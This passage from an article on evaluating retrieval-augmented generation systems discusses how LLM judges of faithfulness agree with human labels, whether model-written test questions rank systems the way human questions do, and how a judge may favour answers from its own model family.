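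On WikiVideo, when people checked every claim against the videos, the ranking from their checks agreed only weakly with other people's ratings of overall quality (average tau 0.12). Readers can like a well-written article even when its sources don't support everything it says. Faithfulness also had little to do with preference in the 280 pairs, where the correlations were near zero. A judge of faithfulness should be tested against human labels for faithfulness, because a good judge can look bad when tested against general preference.

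Scores that agree with human ratings on one dataset may not agree with them on another. On a second set of video articles, from 2025, MIRAGE's own scores had average taus with human ratings between −0.20 and 0.16.

### Can a model write the test questions?

Teams that can't share their documents could each have a model write test questions from their own. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, August 2025) tested whether such questions rank systems in the same order as human ones. It used two public datasets and two collections from the software company Pega, one of product documentation and one of sales material. Each of the four had between 94 and 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote another 100 for each from a sample of the documents.

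Their first experiment kept the generator fixed and varied the retriever, which returned one passage, five, ten, or ten with no minimum similarity. The second kept the retriever fixed and compared five generators, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model. They scored the answers with several measures, among them RAGAS's faithfulness, answer relevance and context precision.

The two sets of questions mostly ranked the retriever settings in the same order. The average tau was 0.84 when van Elburg and colleagues scored answers with BLEU and 0.67 with ROUGE. Four systems form six pairs, and swapping one pair lowers tau by a third, so 0.67 means about one swapped pair per dataset. The rankings of the generators often differed, and some values of tau were negative.

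The good result may be partly due to an easy comparison. On most datasets and measures, systems that retrieved more passages did better, and almost any set of questions would show that one passage is too few. The study doesn't show that synthetic questions could separate two retrievers of similar quality. TRIAD's generated questions shrank even a large gap between two embedding models.

Context precision was an exception even for the retriever settings, with an average tau of 0.08. It was high on GPT-4o's questions whatever the setting, because the first passage was usually enough to answer them. Human questions often needed more passages. For example, a person asked how many state parks there are in Virginia, a question whose answer depends on the year, while GPT-4o asked which award Ethan Peck won at a film festival in 2009. A question written from one passage makes that passage easy to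 retrieve, and every system scored higher on the synthetic questions than on the human ones.

Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two causes for the disagreement in the generator rankings. Synthetic questions are simpler and more specific, so better models have less chance to outperform weaker ones. GPT-4o also wrote the reference answers, which may favour its own style. The reference answers can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings also disagreed on faithfulness and answer relevance, which don't use them.

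In the human benchmark, experts produced the reference answers for the two Pega collections by correcting drafts from an existing RAG system, so those references may favour the model that wrote the drafts. Van Elburg and colleagues also used a basic method to generate the synthetic questions, with no examples in the prompt and without the search filter that ARES applies to its questions. Better questions might rank generators more reliably. Until someone shows that, a company can use generated questions to choose how many passages to retrieve, but it should collect real questions before choosing a model.

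### When the judge and the system are related

Many of these tests use the same model, or models from the same family, for several tasks. ChatGPT wrote WikiEval's questions and both answers, and GPT-3.5 then judged them. In Ru and colleagues' test, GPT-4 was one of the generators, wrote the critiques that the annotators saw, and expanded the short reference answers in most domains. This overlap may lead a judge to overrate related systems.

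Part of the explanation may be that a judge favors phrasing from its own model family, whatever the content. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect this happened with GPT-4o's reference answers, but they didn't test it separately.

The other part is that the judge and the generator may share beliefs. If a generator adds that a restaurant accepts credit cards, which the source doesn't mention, a judge with the same assumption may not notice that the support is missing. If the shared belief is false, the judge could miss that error too. A reference answer or a strict reading of the passage limits this problem by giving the judge a text to compare with. The problem is worst when a judge must decide from its own knowledge whether an answer is true. RAGTruth separately marks claims that may be true but lack support, so a tester could use it to measure how often a judge lets such claims through.

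Some evidence suggests that judges' preference for answers from related models has little effect on faithfulness scores. ChatGPT wrote all the answers in WikiEval, yet RAGAS scored 0.940 with GPT-4o as the judge, 0.922 with Qwen and 0.910 with Llama, a difference of at most one or two pairs. On the 280 pairs, which include answers from Llama 3, the Llama judge agreed with people slightly less than the other two did. That could reflect a mild preference for answers from related models or a weaker judge.

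Li and colleagues trained their own judge, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, to rank answers written by another copy of the same model, some deliberately less faithful than others. The judge then scored 0.992 on WikiEval's pairs, which all came from ChatGPT. This suggests that what a judge learns from one model family's answers can work on another's.

None of this rules out a judge favouring one generator over another. Both answers in a WikiEval pair came from ChatGPT, so a judge that added 0.2 to everything from its own model family would get exactly the same score as one that didn't. To detect that, a tester needs human-labelled answers from several model families and judges from at least two. Suppose people pass 80% of the answers from a GPT model and 80% from a Llama model. The following pass rates for two judges are invented.

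| Judge | GPT model's answers | Llama model's answers | Tilt towards the GPT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| GPT judge | 90% | 84% | +6 |
| Llama judge | 85% | 88% | −3 |

The GPT and Llama judges tilt in opposite directions, so model family is a more likely reason for the GPT judge's six-point tilt than the GPT model's mistakes being hard for any judge to detect. RAGTruth has the data needed for this comparison, since GPT, Llama and Mistral models answered the same inputs and people labelled every response. None of the tests above reports its judges' errors by family.

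Using a judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution for a company that can't run such a test. It may not be enough, because models from different companies are probably trained on much of the same text and can make the same factual errors. A judge can also be less accurate on one system than another when it is related to neither. In Fiedler's experiment, for example, Mistral Large marked Gemma's answers less accurately than Qwen's. Labelling a few dozen answers from each system would show a large bias of either kind.
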